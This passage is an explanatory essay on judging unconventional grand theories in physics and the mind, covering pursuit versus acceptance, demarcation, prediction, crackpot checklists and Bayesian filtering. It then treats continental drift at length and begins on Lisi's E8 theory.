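# How to judge an unconventional grand theory of physics or the mind

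## What it means to take a theory seriously, and the usual tests

A grand theory claims to explain a whole domain, such as physics or cognition, from one idea. Recent examples in physics include Garrett Lisi's proposal that a single symmetrical mathematical structure, called E8, contains every known particle and force, and Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive physics from simple rules that repeatedly rewrite a network. In the study of the mind, Jeff Hawkins holds that the cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) consists of thousands of similar units that each learn complete models of objects, while integrated information theory equates consciousness with a mathematical quantity that any physical system can have. Such theories often come from outside the profession they would change, or from its edge, and few specialists have time to check them. People who meet one, whether funders or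 curious readers, usually have to judge it before anybody has worked through it in full.

Grand theories are hard to judge partly because many are frameworks, general schemes within which people can build many specific models, versions definite enough to give checkable results. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation form a framework. Combined with a list of planets and their masses and positions, they form a specific model, which an astronomer can use to work out where to point a telescope tonight to see one of those planets. If the planet is somewhere else, the model is wrong, but the fault may lie in the list rather than the laws. A grand theory without any specific models gives no results that could be checked in this way.

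### Reading, pursuing and accepting

Taking a theory seriously can mean reading it, working on it or believing it. Reading a bad one wastes an evening. Pursuit means spending research time on a theory without yet believing it, which can take years. Acceptance means treating a theory as true or established, for instance by teaching it to students or basing medical treatment on it.

In 1977 the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it, and *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) builds on that distinction. It adopts the philosopher Peter Achinstein's description of pursuit as stating a hypothesis as exactly as possible, relating it to other hypotheses, applying it in new areas, and working out and testing its consequences. Scientists can do all this without believing the hypothesis or even thinking it probable. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt,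 2023) describes how, for most of the nineteenth century, many chemists put time and resources into developing John Dalton's atomic theory while remaining reluctant or unwilling to accept it.

Arguments too weak to justify believing a theory can still justify spending a year on it. Duerr and Fischer regard an analogy with a successful theory, or a rule of thumb, as legitimate grounds for choosing what to work on, though neither proves anything. Rival theories can also coexist more easily at this stage, since two groups can each pursue their own without either being irrational. But limited resources restrict how many theories people can pursue. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that hypotheses arrive in an "overwhelming flood" while testing any one of them uses up time, energy and money. Duerr and Fischer take from Peirce the rule that, between two projects that need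 the same effort, researchers should choose the one with the larger expected gain in knowledge, and between two with the same expected gain, the one that needs less effort. Usually the projects differ in both respects, so somebody competent has to weigh them up, and Duerr and Fischer do not expect to reduce that judgment to a formula. The search for the Higgs boson was an unusually safe choice by this rule, because physicists expected to learn a great deal whether or not they found the particle. Few grand theories are as safe, because years of work on a wrong one may leave little except some mathematics.

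The distinction matters especially for grand theories because their main attraction is how much they would explain. In a Durham University thesis, Nyrup argues that explanatory power is mainly a reason to pursue a hypothesis, not to accept it. Some philosophers disagree and count explanatory scope as evidence of truth. But even on their view, a theory has to provide the explanations, and most of those claimed for a new framework haven't been worked out yet.

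### What makes a theory fringe

A fringe theory is a theory that most specialists in its field neither use nor discuss. The word describes only the theory's standing, so a fringe theory may be true. The historian Gordin prefers "fringe" to "pseudoscience" in *The problem with pseudoscience* (2017), partly because nobody calls their own work pseudoscience. The doctrines labeled pseudoscience, from astrology to cold fusion, also share no essential property, only their distance from the scientific consensus.

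Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, proposes three ways to measure that distance. The first is how rarely the field's peer-reviewed journals publish proposals or criticism of the theory. The second is whether its supporters dwell on anomalies, meaning observations that the established theory does not explain, or reinterpret known data through unusual concepts. The third is how many ordinary norms of science the theory defies, such as consistency with established laws, a conceivable mechanism, and an author trained in the subject.

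Gradowski thinks scientists prefer not to see that they cannot confidently discount theories for breaking with tradition and also value them for their power to innovate. In her view, the habits that protect established knowledge also delay discoveries. Her examples include the famous case of continental drift, which geologists ridiculed for half a century before they adopted it, and the less familiar one of magnetic navigation in birds. In 1859 von Middendorff proposed that birds navigate by the Earth's magnetic field. Twenty years later, the biologist August Weismann called the idea absurd in the journal *Nature*. Experimenters then looked for an effect, for instance by giving a carrier pigeon a magnet, and found none. Nobody knew of a mechanism, and the field seemed far too weak for an animal to detect. In the 1950s biologists discovered that birds steer by the sun and the stars, which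 appeared to leave nothing to explain. In 1966 a doctoral student, Wolfgang Wiltschko, and his professor, Friedrich Merkel, used electric coils to shift magnetic north around European robins, and the robins changed direction to match.

The sceptics had decent reasons. A careful reader in 1960 would have found a string of failed experiments, no mechanism and a better rival, and would have put the idea aside. The case supports Gradowski's claim that dismissing an idea can do harm, but it doesn't show that anybody reasoned badly.

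The usual reply is that attention is limited. In *The Alternative-Science Respectability Checklist*, the physicist Carroll (2007) points out that scientists who gave equal attention to every conceivable hypothesis would never do anything else. Gradowski grants that the vast majority of fringe theories seem to fail, but adds that this is unsurprising when everyone is hostile to them, and that most mainstream theories fail too. On resources, she answers that independent researchers usually pay for their own work, and that scientists might even save effort by not shaming it.

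That answer works for tolerance in her minimal sense, which requires only that scientists refrain from interfering. But where a fringe theory's supporters have not produced a competitive version of it, she also wants researchers to work out the most charitable interpretation themselves, as a matter of due diligence. That takes experts' time, which is scarce. Her list of vindicated theories shows that dismissal sometimes delays a discovery, but it cannot show how often, because it leaves out the theories that deserved to be dismissed. In a revised version, Gradowski (2026) words the conclusion more cautiously, writing that intolerance "can even be" harmful to science, where the earlier abstract had "is".

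Dubova and Wagner (2026) offer some independent support for a looser policy. In *Nearly neutral theories may facilitate scientific progress*, they suggest that exploring theories with no clear advantage over existing ones can help science in the long run, much as genetic changes with no immediate effect can help a species evolve. This is an argument from analogy, so by the standards above it is a reason to try the policy but only a weak reason to believe it works.

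Accepting an unconventional theory can do far more harm than testing it. In the early 2000s South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, embraced theories that deny the viral cause of AIDS and withheld medication. Bárdos and Tuboly (2025), in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, cite an estimate of more than 300,000 deaths. Gradowski uses the same episode to warn that tolerating a theory can lead to believing it. Testing those theories in a laboratory while patients kept receiving their drugs would have risked mainly the researchers' time.

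### Why no single line divides science from pseudoscience

A reliable test for pseudoscience would let a funder discard most bad proposals unread. Philosophers call the search for such a test the demarcation problem. Karl Popper proposed the best-known solution, that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Einstein's theory of gravity met this standard because it predicted a specific figure for how much the sun bends starlight, and astronomers photographing the 1919 eclipse could have found a different one. Popper thought Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis failed because an analyst could explain any behaviour by some unconscious motive.

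However, scientists do not drop a theory at the first contrary observation, and often they are right not to. When Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws, Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed an unknown planet. Observers found Neptune in 1846. Le Verrier then proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's odd motion, but nobody ever found it. He reasoned the same way in both cases, and a strict follower of Popper would have rejected both attempts to save Newton's laws.

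Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher of science, therefore proposed judging whole research programmes over time. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of further assumptions that they adjust to fit the evidence. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to new and unexpected facts, such as the existence of Neptune, and degenerating if they only explain away contrary evidence. This approach suits grand theories better than Popper's test does, since most of them are frameworks that their supporters keep revising. Its weakness is that it has no deadline. The Higgs boson and gravitational waves each took decades to confirm, and an impatient judge could have given up on either.

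In 1983 Laudan attacked the whole attempt to separate science from pseudoscience. He argued that Popper's criterion counts flat-Earth theory and astrology as scientific as long as their supporters name some observation that would change their minds. Gordin adds that the criterion can also exclude real science, since cosmology and geology study past events nobody can repeat and so do not always make the sharp predictions Popper wanted. Most philosophers came to agree that no single criterion will do. In a survey of 176 members of the American Philosophy of Science Association that Bárdos and Tuboly cite, 89 percent said that science has no universal demarcation criterion. Pigliucci and others have since revived the subject with approaches that weigh several features together. People agree much more about particular cases than about general criteria, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of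 Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008). Hardly any scientist hesitates to call astrology pseudoscience, for example, but such agreement is little help in judging a new framework, for which no settled verdict exists.

### Prediction, peer review and replication

Because there is no single dividing line, people use several partial tests. The most respected is novel prediction, in which a theory implies a result that nobody yet knows and that rival theories give no reason to expect. Accommodation, by contrast, is fitting a theory to results already known.

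Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predicting a fact supports a theory more than fitting a fact already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that shows why prediction seems to count for more. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds a guess for toss 100. Another predicts all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 prove correct. Although both now hold the same hypothesis and the same 99 results agree with it, almost anyone would trust the forecaster more on toss 100. The reciter only had to remember the results, but the chance of guessing 99 fair tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the forecaster very probably has a reliable method.

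John Maynard Keynes thought that proposing a hypothesis before seeing the data added nothing in itself to the evidence for it. People who do so usually have some other ground for the hypothesis, and Keynes thought the extra support came from that ground. Fitting a hypothesis to data already in hand can also provide good evidence. If someone draws many tickets from an urn and estimates the share of black ones from the draws, the estimate fits the data by construction but is still well supported, because there was only one number to adjust. The motion of Mercury is an intermediate case. Astronomers already knew about the anomaly, but Einstein did not use it to build general relativity, and many philosophers count the agreement almost as highly as a prediction. A reader should therefore ask how much freedom the theorist had to make the theory fit, since a framework with hundreds of possible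 versions can fit nearly anything.

A successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory used to make it, and perhaps only as approximations. Astronomers found Neptune using Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein's theory later replaced.

In peer review, a journal asks specialists to assess a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. A favourable review shows that a few competent people found no error they considered fatal. It does not show that the theory is true, and its worth depends on who the reviewers are. Gordin describes how followers of Immanuel Velikovsky, who argued in 1950 that Venus began as a comet and nearly struck the Earth in historical times, founded journals with footnotes, orbital calculations and referees from their own ranks. Rejection is also uncertain evidence. According to Gradowski, 15 journals turned down the paper in which Lynn Margulis argued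 for endosymbiosis, the now standard view that some parts of complex cells descend from free-living bacteria.

Replication means repeating a study independently to see whether the result holds. It catches flukes and errors that a reviewer cannot see from the manuscript. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. About half succeeded, though the figure ranged from 29 to 75 percent across thirteen definitions of success. The typical effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. An unreplicated experiment in these fields is therefore weak support for any claim, especially a theory of the whole mind.

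A successful replication confirms an effect but not the explanation for it, since several theories may predict the same effect. To decide between them, researchers sometimes set up an adversarial collaboration, a study for which supporters of rival theories agree on the design and predictions in advance. If a theory has produced no experiments, there is nothing to replicate, and the nearest equivalent is for an outsider to repeat the derivations.

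### Three checklists

All of these tests take time, and scientists who receive unsolicited theories every week want something faster. The mathematical physicist Baez, who had long moderated an internet discussion group on physics, offered a points system, half in jest, in *The Crackpot Index* (1998). Every theory starts at minus 5 points. It gains 1 point for each statement widely agreed to be false, 2 for each vacuous one and 3 for each logically inconsistent one. Each word in capital letters adds 5 points, a favourable comparison of oneself with Einstein adds 10, and a comparison with Galileo adds 40. The largest single penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without giving concrete testable predictions.

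About two dozen of Baez's 36 scoring items concern the author's manner, such as boasts, grievances and odd typography, and the rest concern content. The weights also favor manner, with one mention of Galileo adding about as many points as thirteen contradictions. The logician Restall (2003), in *A Crackpot Index*, noticed with pleasure how few points Baez gives for outright inconsistency. This makes some sense for filtering an inbox, because anyone can spot capital letters in seconds, while finding a contradiction requires understanding the theory. Manner is probably also informative, since a person who blames a conspiracy for every rejection is unlikely to have corrected many mistakes. But it is information about the author, and rewriting the paper politely would remove most of the points without changing the theory.

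Carroll asks authors to do three things that bear on content: learn what the field already knows, confront the main objections to their claim, and present it completely and unambiguously so that others can use it without them. On objections, Carroll says that a working cosmologist who gets a paper that seems to violate well-understood theory looks in the introduction for a paragraph that admits the conflict and explains why the usual reasoning does not apply. If the paragraph is missing, the cosmologist throws the paper away. This check is quick but still concerns the substance. It is most precise where the field has a no-go theorem, a proof that no theory with certain stated properties can exist. An author whose theory seems to fall under one has to say which assumption of the proof the theory avoids.

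Carroll's demand for clarity is a response to alternative scientists he has often met, who offer to explain any experimental result, provided that someone else supplies the result first. In the terms above, they are offering unlimited accommodation. Carroll wants a theory that anyone can use to make predictions, including people who dislike its inventor.

’t Hooft (2017), in *The importance of recognising fringe science*, writes for students who might mistake a fluent amateur for an authority. Some of his warning signs concern manner, especially the charge that mainstream scientists defend wrong ideas to protect their salaries. The more useful ones concern content, such as his observation that fringe authors spend most of their pages attacking the standard theory and rarely give a quantitative replacement. He also advises extreme scepticism towards any claim that would require several well-established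 results to be wrong at once. Carroll's example of a perpetual-motion machine shows why. The machine is made of atoms and electromagnetic fields, and the laws that govern them imply conservation of energy, so its inventor has to overturn those laws as well.

’t Hooft's remaining signs concern where a paper appears. Physicists commonly post preprints, papers made public before peer review, on a server called arXiv, which asks authors without a university affiliation to find an established scientist to endorse them. Those who cannot may turn to viXra, a server that does not judge scientific content. ’t Hooft considers it a bad sign if a paper is on viXra or has not appeared in a professional journal, though he says he knows of some exceptions on viXra. Venue reflects the decisions of other people, who may have read the paper or only looked at the author's affiliation.

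Gradowski finds that nearly all the successful fringe theories she has studied began with outsiders to the field, so a rule against outsiders would have excluded most of them. Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, read geology for only a few months before he made continental drift public. Carroll's rule is milder because it requires knowledge rather than a degree, but a strict examiner might have failed Wegener on that too. It seems best to use manner and venue only to decide what to read first. A decision to pursue a theory should rest on the items about content, and none of the three lists comes close to justifying acceptance.

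### A worked example with invented numbers

How much a favourable result on such a check should change anyone's mind depends on the base rate, the share of theories of a given kind that turn out to be worth the attention. Nobody has measured this rate for grand theories, so the figures below are invented, only to show the arithmetic.

When good theories are rare, one that passes a quite accurate check can still be almost certainly bad. Suppose that 1 theory in 1,000 is worthwhile, and that a check passes 80 percent of good theories and 5 percent of bad ones. Out of 1,000 theories, an average of 0.8 good ones and 49.95 bad ones will pass. The chance that a theory that passed is good is therefore 0.8 divided by 50.75, or about 1.6 percent.

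Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same result more briefly. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often good theories pass the check than bad ones do, here 80 divided by 5, or 16. Passing the check multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 999 by 16, giving 16 to 999. Passing a second, independent check of the same quality multiplies them by 16 again, giving 256 to 999, a probability of about 20 percent. Passing a third would raise it to about 80 percent.

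These figures fit the three decisions fairly well. A 1.6 percent chance may be enough to justify an hour's reading if the theory would matter a great deal. At 20 percent, pursuing the theory starts to look worthwhile, depending on the resources required. Even 80 percent would be weak grounds for putting it in a textbook. The filtering also rejects good theories, which is what worries Gradowski. Two such checks together throw out 36 percent of them, and three throw out almost half.

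This result depends on the checks being independent, meaning that a bad theory that has passed one check is no more likely than any other bad theory to pass the next. If bad theories that passed the first check instead have a 50 percent chance of passing the second, about 25 of them survive both checks instead of two or three. The second check then adds almost nothing, and the probability after two passes is about 2.5 percent instead of 20.

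The usual checks on a theory tend not to be independent. A calm tone, proper references, an arXiv endorsement and a university address often appear together because they all come from scientific training, and plenty of trained scientists have bad ideas. A chatbot can now supply the tone and formatting to someone without that training. A journal's referees and a funder's advisers may be the same few specialists, or may have learned the same assumptions from the same teachers, so a shared blind spot can lead both groups to accept a bad theory or reject a good one. Checks come closer to independence when they can go wrong for different reasons. A mathematician with no stake in the theory can redo the central calculation, and an experimenter who expects it to fail can test a prediction, and neither result depends much on how the paper is written or who endorsed it.

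## Continental drift, rejected for decades and then accepted

Supporters of unconventional theories often point to continental drift. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, Pangaea, which broke into pieces that slowly moved apart. Most geologists rejected the idea for about fifty years. Geologists now accept plate tectonics, in which the Earth's outer shell consists of large moving plates that carry the continents.

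### Wegener's evidence

When Wegener published, geologists had two main accounts of continents and oceans, and both had serious problems. Permanentists held that continents and oceans had stayed in place since early in the Earth's history. Contractionists held that the Earth was still cooling and shrinking, so that its crust wrinkled into mountains and sometimes collapsed, turning land into sea floor. Paleontologists had already found very similar fossils on continents that an ocean now separates. Šešelja's *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach* also gives the example of earthworms, which can hardly cross an ocean. Permanentists could not explain such similarities. Contractionists proposed that land bridges had once connected the continents and then sunk.

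Wegener replied that land bridges could not sink, because the light rock of the continents floats on denser material below, as an iceberg floats in water. Many measurements by then supported this principle, called isostasy. Another difficulty for the contraction theory was that radioactive elements in the crust give off heat. In 1909 the Irish physicist John Joly argued that the Earth was therefore probably not cooling at all.

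Drift explained the fossils without land bridges. It also explained why coalfields and mountain ranges that end on one side of the Atlantic seem to continue on the other. A textbook from Lumen Learning describes traces of ice sheets, about 300 million years old, in South America, Africa, India, Antarctica and Australia. These traces make sense if those lands once lay together in a cold region. A colder Earth would not account for them, since other regions were warm at about the same time. The matching coastlines of Africa and South America are now the best-known evidence, but they were less persuasive then because critics thought Wegener had to alter the shapes arbitrarily to make them fit.

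### The objections of the 1920s

The main objection was that nothing seemed able to move a continent. Wegener suggested two forces, a push towards the equator caused by the Earth's rotation and a tidal pull from the sun and moon. Both exist, but the historian Homer Le Grand, whom Šešelja quotes, writes that drift would have needed a force nearly a million times stronger. Critics were right that these forces were too weak, and also right to doubt that continents could plough through the rock of the ocean floor without crumbling.

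The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had a weaker argument. Earthquake waves pass through the Earth's interior as they would through a rigid solid, so Jeffreys concluded that continents could not move through it. Wegener answered, correctly, that rock can resist a sudden shock and still flow under slight pressure over a very long time. He could point to Scandinavia, which has been rising since its ice sheet melted, apparently because rock is flowing back underneath it.

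Wegener's attempt to measure the drift directly went badly. *Wegener Theory*, a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, says that expeditions determined the longitude of Sabine Island, off East Greenland, in 1823, 1870 and 1906. Wegener inferred from the differences that Greenland was moving west at about 30 metres a year. Lumen Learning gives another of his estimates, 11 metres a year between Greenland and Scandinavia, and adds that he admitted the measurements were inaccurate. Later evidence from the sea floor implies about 2 centimetres a year, so his figures were roughly 1,500 and 550 times too high. The island would have moved about 2.5 kilometres between 1823 and 1906 at 30 metres a year. Longitude was found by comparing local time with the time at a reference point, and a timing error of 20 seconds would produce the same shift at that latitude. It was also uncertain whether the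 expeditions had measured from the same spot.

Some critics objected to Wegener's manner. In a 1922 review, reproduced in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, Philip Lake complained that "he is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". Lake had some reason to say this. When geologists pointed to apparent glacial deposits near Boston, which Wegener's reconstruction placed in the tropics, Wegener suggested that they might not be glacial. Others attacked him as an outsider, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, but being an outsider has no bearing on whether continents move.

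Wegener's critics were right to reject his explanation of how the continents moved and his measurement of that movement, but these objections did not explain the fossils, the rocks or the traces of ice. The land bridges proposed to explain the fossils had a physical problem at least as serious as the one in Wegener's theory.

### How the sea floor changed minds

New evidence came first from magnetism in old rocks on land. Many rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from when they formed, which lets geophysicists work out where the magnetic pole appeared to be at that time. In the 1950s they found that rocks from Europe and North America gave different paths for the pole over time, but that the paths largely agreed if the two continents had once been closer together. This revived interest in drift, but there was still no accepted mechanism.

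In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess proposed a mechanism for continental drift called sea-floor spreading. Hot material rises at long underwater mountain chains, called mid-ocean ridges, and forms new sea floor. The floor moves away on both sides and eventually sinks back into the Earth at deep trenches. Continents ride along with the moving floor, so they do not have to plough through it.

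Hess's idea became testable when geophysicists combined it with the discovery that the Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses. As new sea floor cools, it becomes magnetized in the direction of the field. If the floor keeps spreading while the field keeps reversing, it should carry magnetic stripes parallel to the ridge, in mirrored patterns on either side. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley submitted this hypothesis to two journals in early 1963, and both rejected it as too speculative, according to the Government of Canada's *87. Seafloor Spreading (1963)*. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews published essentially the same idea that September.

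Surveys had already found magnetic stripes in the northeast Pacific, so the idea was partly fitted to known data. It also made a new prediction, that the stripes would be symmetrical about a ridge, but the evidence for this was poor at first. Vine (1966) concedes in *Spreading of the Ocean Floor* that the idea initially had very little concrete support and in some ways raised more problems than it solved. For instance, nobody could match any stripe except the central one from one crossing of a ridge to the next.

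In 1965 the American research ship *Eltanin* measured the magnetic field while crossing a ridge in the South Pacific. In *Magnetic Anomalies over the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge*, Pitman and Heirtzler (1966) compared one of the ship's magnetic profiles with the same profile reversed, and the two matched in fine detail out to about 500 kilometres from the ridge. Malinverno, in a tribute to Pitman, writes that earlier work had shown symmetry only to about 100 kilometres.

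Geologists had dated the field's recent reversals from volcanic rocks on land, so they could also work out how fast the sea floor was spreading. One reversal happened about 3.4 million years ago, and the matching stripe edge lies about 150 kilometres from the South Pacific ridge, so the floor on that side moved about 4.4 centimetres a year. Vine gives the same figure for this profile, and Pitman and Heirtzler give 4.5. Since the floor moves away from the ridge on both sides, the two sides separate at about 9 centimetres a year.

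The evidence was strong because a single spreading rate fitted several stripes at once, and because the pattern also worked elsewhere. Fitting one stripe would have shown little, since some rate can always be chosen to fit it. Pitman and Heirtzler compressed the South Pacific pattern by a factor of 4.5, to represent spreading at 1 centimetre a year, and it broadly matched the stripes along the Reykjanes Ridge, south of Iceland. Vine reached the same rate there without using the stripes. He divided the ocean's width on each side of the ridge, about 600 kilometres, by the age of volcanic rocks that may date from its opening, about 60 million years.

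The theory also implied a reversal of Earth's magnetic field that Vine failed to notice. In 1965 he and Tuzo Wilson calculated the spreading rate of a ridge off Vancouver Island using a list of reversals that lacked a brief one about 900,000 years ago, and the rate looked very erratic. Other researchers then discovered the missing reversal independently, and adding it to the list made the rate much steadier. Vine remarks that he and Wilson could have predicted the reversal if they had had more faith in the idea.

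In *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, Pellegrini (2022) disputes the usual story that better evidence or a better theory settled the debate. Several distinguished scientists rejected Hess's theory at a Royal Society symposium in 1964, and in 1972 one author still wrote that the continents had almost certainly not moved. In a survey of geologists, acceptance depended little on how well they knew the literature. Pellegrini thinks that supporters of moving continents prevailed largely by gaining influential positions in universities. But the symposium took place before the *Eltanin* results, and the survey may show only that many geologists relied on colleagues who had studied the evidence. According to a University of Pittsburgh seminar handout, members of Maurice Ewing's group had called the magnetic data unreliable but changed their minds in 1966 and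 1967. That timing suggests that the evidence mattered a good deal.

### Was drift worth pursuing earlier?

Philosophers mostly agree that geologists were right not to accept Wegener's theory when it appeared, but they disagree more about whether it was already worth pursuing. In a chapter, Šešelja and Erik Weber argue that it was, and that geologists who denied this were irrational. They ask whether a theory explains important facts that its rivals do not, whether it is at least as unified and as well connected to other sciences as they are, and whether it offers a way to work on its main problems. They then ask whether it continues to improve.

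The theory of drift did improve in the 1920s. The American geologist Frederick Wright saw that an expert could check its prediction that rocks match across the Atlantic. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for Alexander du Toit, a leading specialist in South African geology, to examine the coast of South America. Du Toit found that some rock layers differed less across the ocean than within each continent, and concluded that the two coasts had once been no more than 400 to 800 kilometres apart. A few years later the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactive heat drives slow currents beneath the crust, which carry the continents along. Holmes had no direct evidence for the currents and called the idea a working hypothesis. Even Jeffreys admitted that this mechanism made drift physically possible, though very unlikely.

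Many of Wegener's supporters asked only that geologists investigate the theory, so arguments against accepting it did not really answer them. Some opponents objected even to investigating it. The German geologist Max Semper refused to pursue what he called an absurd theory, and in 1944 the American Bailey Willis published an article calling drift a fairy tale.

Šešelja and Weber's standard is fairly lenient. They give Wegener credit for his two forces, although both were far too weak, because the proposal showed researchers what to examine next. Many bad theories could earn credit in the same way. The historian Rachel Laudan thinks that the theory of drift made no progress, or even regressed, between 1930 and 1955. Šešelja and Weber reply that this is unfair to the 1930s, when measurements of gravity at sea favoured the version of isostasy that suited drift, but they accept that hardly anyone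 worked on the theory in the 1940s.

Whether it is rational to pursue a theory also depends on who would pursue it. *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, by Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, defines pursuit as rational for a particular person or group if it serves a particular set of goals. So geologists as a group could have had good reason to keep some people working on drift, while most individual geologists had good reason to work on something else. In that case, the charge of irrationality applies to those who ridiculed the work on drift rather than those who merely left it alone.

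### What a careful reader could have concluded in 1930

In *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, Fano and Macchia estimate how probable drift should have seemed at the time. They start at 5 percent and adjust the odds for six kinds of evidence. Fossils, rocks and past climates each multiply the odds by 9, and the coastlines multiply them by 2.25. The lack of direct evidence of movement divides the odds by 9, and American data that fitted a rival picture of the crust divide them by 2.25. This gives a probability of 81 percent, so they conclude that it was rational at least to pursue drift, if not to accept it.

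This result depends heavily on treating the fossils, rocks and climates as independent. A sunken continent between Africa and South America, which some contractionists proposed, would have explained both the fossils and the matching rocks. Counting those two as one piece of evidence lowers the result to 32 percent, and counting all three as one returns it to 5 percent because the remaining factors cancel out. Fano and Macchia also chose their figures knowing the continents do move, which probably made the evidence look stronger.

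In 1930, a reasonable estimate of the probability that the continents had drifted seems to be about one in three, though the exact number means little. A careful non-specialist could have seen that Wegener's forces were too weak and his Greenland speeds unreliable, but also that the established theories had serious faults. Holmes had offered a possible mechanism, and du Toit's fieldwork had gone well. This justified paying for more expeditions like du Toit's, but not teaching drift as fact. Someone who deferred to most geologists would have been wrong about the continents but not unreasonable. More work in the 1930s might not have settled the question much sooner, since the decisive test needed magnetic surveys of the oceans and a dated list of reversals of the Earth's magnetic field, and neither existed yet.

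### Why citing Wegener says little about a new theory

Wegener is famous because he turned out to be largely right, and few people retell the stories of outsiders whom experts were right to reject. Lists of vindicated outsiders, such as Gradowski's, therefore invite survivorship bias, the error of judging a group only by its successful members. Twenty successes would be impressive out of 100 rejected grand theories but negligible out of 100,000, and nobody has counted the rejected theories.

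Some unconventional claims in geology have failed. In 1858 the geographer Antonio Snider-Pellegrini argued from identical fossil plants that the continents had once been together. He also argued that the Earth changed greatly in size around the time of Noah's flood. People who cite him as a forerunner of Wegener have less reason to mention that second claim. In 1971 the American petroleum geologist Arthur Meyerhoff and a colleague argued that plate tectonics could not be true, because it would have prevented coal from forming. Like Wegener, Meyerhoff opposed a consensus, but the one he opposed has held.

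Rejection by experts is poor evidence for a theory. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts at first reject 90 percent of good grand theories and 99 percent of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 99, or about 0.91, so rejection makes a theory slightly less likely to be good. Wegener's case shows only that rejection does not prove a theory wrong. Indiscriminate praise for dissent can also do harm. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* criticizes a philosophical defence of dissent for overlooking how dissent has been used as a political tool, for example to cast doubt on the link between tobacco and cancer.

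A comparison with Wegener is more useful when it concerns the content of his theory. Continental drift explained specific observations that rival theories could not, and within about fifteen years other geologists were testing and improving it. A new theory that has got that far deserves attention whether or not experts have rejected it.

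## Lisi's E8 theory and Weinstein's Geometric Unity

Geologists had to wait decades for the ship surveys and dated rocks that settled the debate over continental drift. A theory that makes definite mathematical claims can fail much sooner, because checking the mathematics takes no new data, but somebody has to write the mathematics down first. Garrett Lisi did so for E8 theory in 2007, and within eighteen months two specialists had proved that it could not work as stated. Eric Weinstein, a mathematician who had left academia, presented a theory called Geometric Unity in a 2013 lecture but released no written version until 2021.

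### Symmetry groups and the known particles

A symmetry is a change that leaves something looking the same, such as turning a square by 90 degrees. An object's symmetries together form its symmetry group. A square has eight symmetries, but a sphere looks the same after a turn by any angle about any axis. Describing such a turn takes three numbers, so the group of rotations has three dimensions.

Physicists describe forces with continuous groups of this kind. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and of every force except gravity, uses a group with 12 dimensions. Each dimension corresponds to a force-carrying particle. Eight of these particles carry the strong force, and the other four carry electromagnetism and the weak force. Matter particles such as electrons and quarks belong to a different class, the fermions. In the Standard Model, the group acts on fermions but does not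 include them.

Since the 1970s, physicists have tried to fit the 12-dimensional group inside a larger one, so that the separate forces become parts of a single force. One of the first attempts used a 24-dimensional group and implied that protons decay fairly quickly, which experiments ruled out. E8 has 248 dimensions and is the largest of the five "exceptional" groups, the simple groups that fall outside the infinite families containing all the others.

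### What Lisi proposed

Lisi has a doctorate in physics but worked outside universities. In *An Exceptionally Simple Theory of Everything* (2007), he put gravity, the other forces and all the fermions inside E8. Eight of E8's 248 dimensions serve as coordinates, and the other 240 each correspond to a point, called a root, in an eight-dimensional space. Lisi assigned a particle to every root, so that the root's coordinates give the particle's charges and spin.

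When two particles combine to make a third, their coordinates should add up to those of the third. For example, two coordinates describe the strong force, whose charges physicists label with colors. One gluon, a carrier of that force, is at (1, 0), and a green quark is at (−0.5, 0.29). Their sum is (0.5, 0.29), the position of a red quark, and a green quark does turn red when it absorbs this gluon.

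Lisi found the overall fit very tight, with only a handful of new particles and no adjustable numbers, and wrote that the theory would "either succeed or fail spectacularly". He also acknowledged its weak points. Fermions come in three generations; the electron, for example, has two heavier copies, the muon and the tau. Lisi could give the first generation the right charges and spins, but the other two came out right only if he treated them as equivalent to the first under a rotation called triality. He described this as the least understood part of the theory. He had also chosen the equations of motion by hand to match known physics.

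In the paper, Lisi also addressed an obvious objection, as Carroll recommends in his checklist. The Coleman–Mandula theorem forbids merging the symmetries of spacetime with those of the other forces. Lisi pointed out that the theorem assumes the symmetries of flat spacetime, while spacetime in his theory is curved.

Newspapers liked Lisi, who surfed, and the *Daily Telegraph* ran the headline "Surfer dude's theory of everything". Physicists were mostly critical, but Lee Smolin, a prominent quantum gravity researcher, praised the theory.

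### The Distler–Garibaldi theorem

The physicist Jacques Distler and the mathematician Skip Garibaldi published the decisive criticism, *There is no "Theory of Everything" inside E8*, in 2009. They first count the dimensions available for fermions. A full turn of 360 degrees reverses the sign of a fermion's description but leaves a force-carrying particle's unchanged. This splits E8 into a part that changes sign, which must contain all the fermions, and a part that does not. The sign-changing part has 112 or 128 dimensions, depending on the version of E8.

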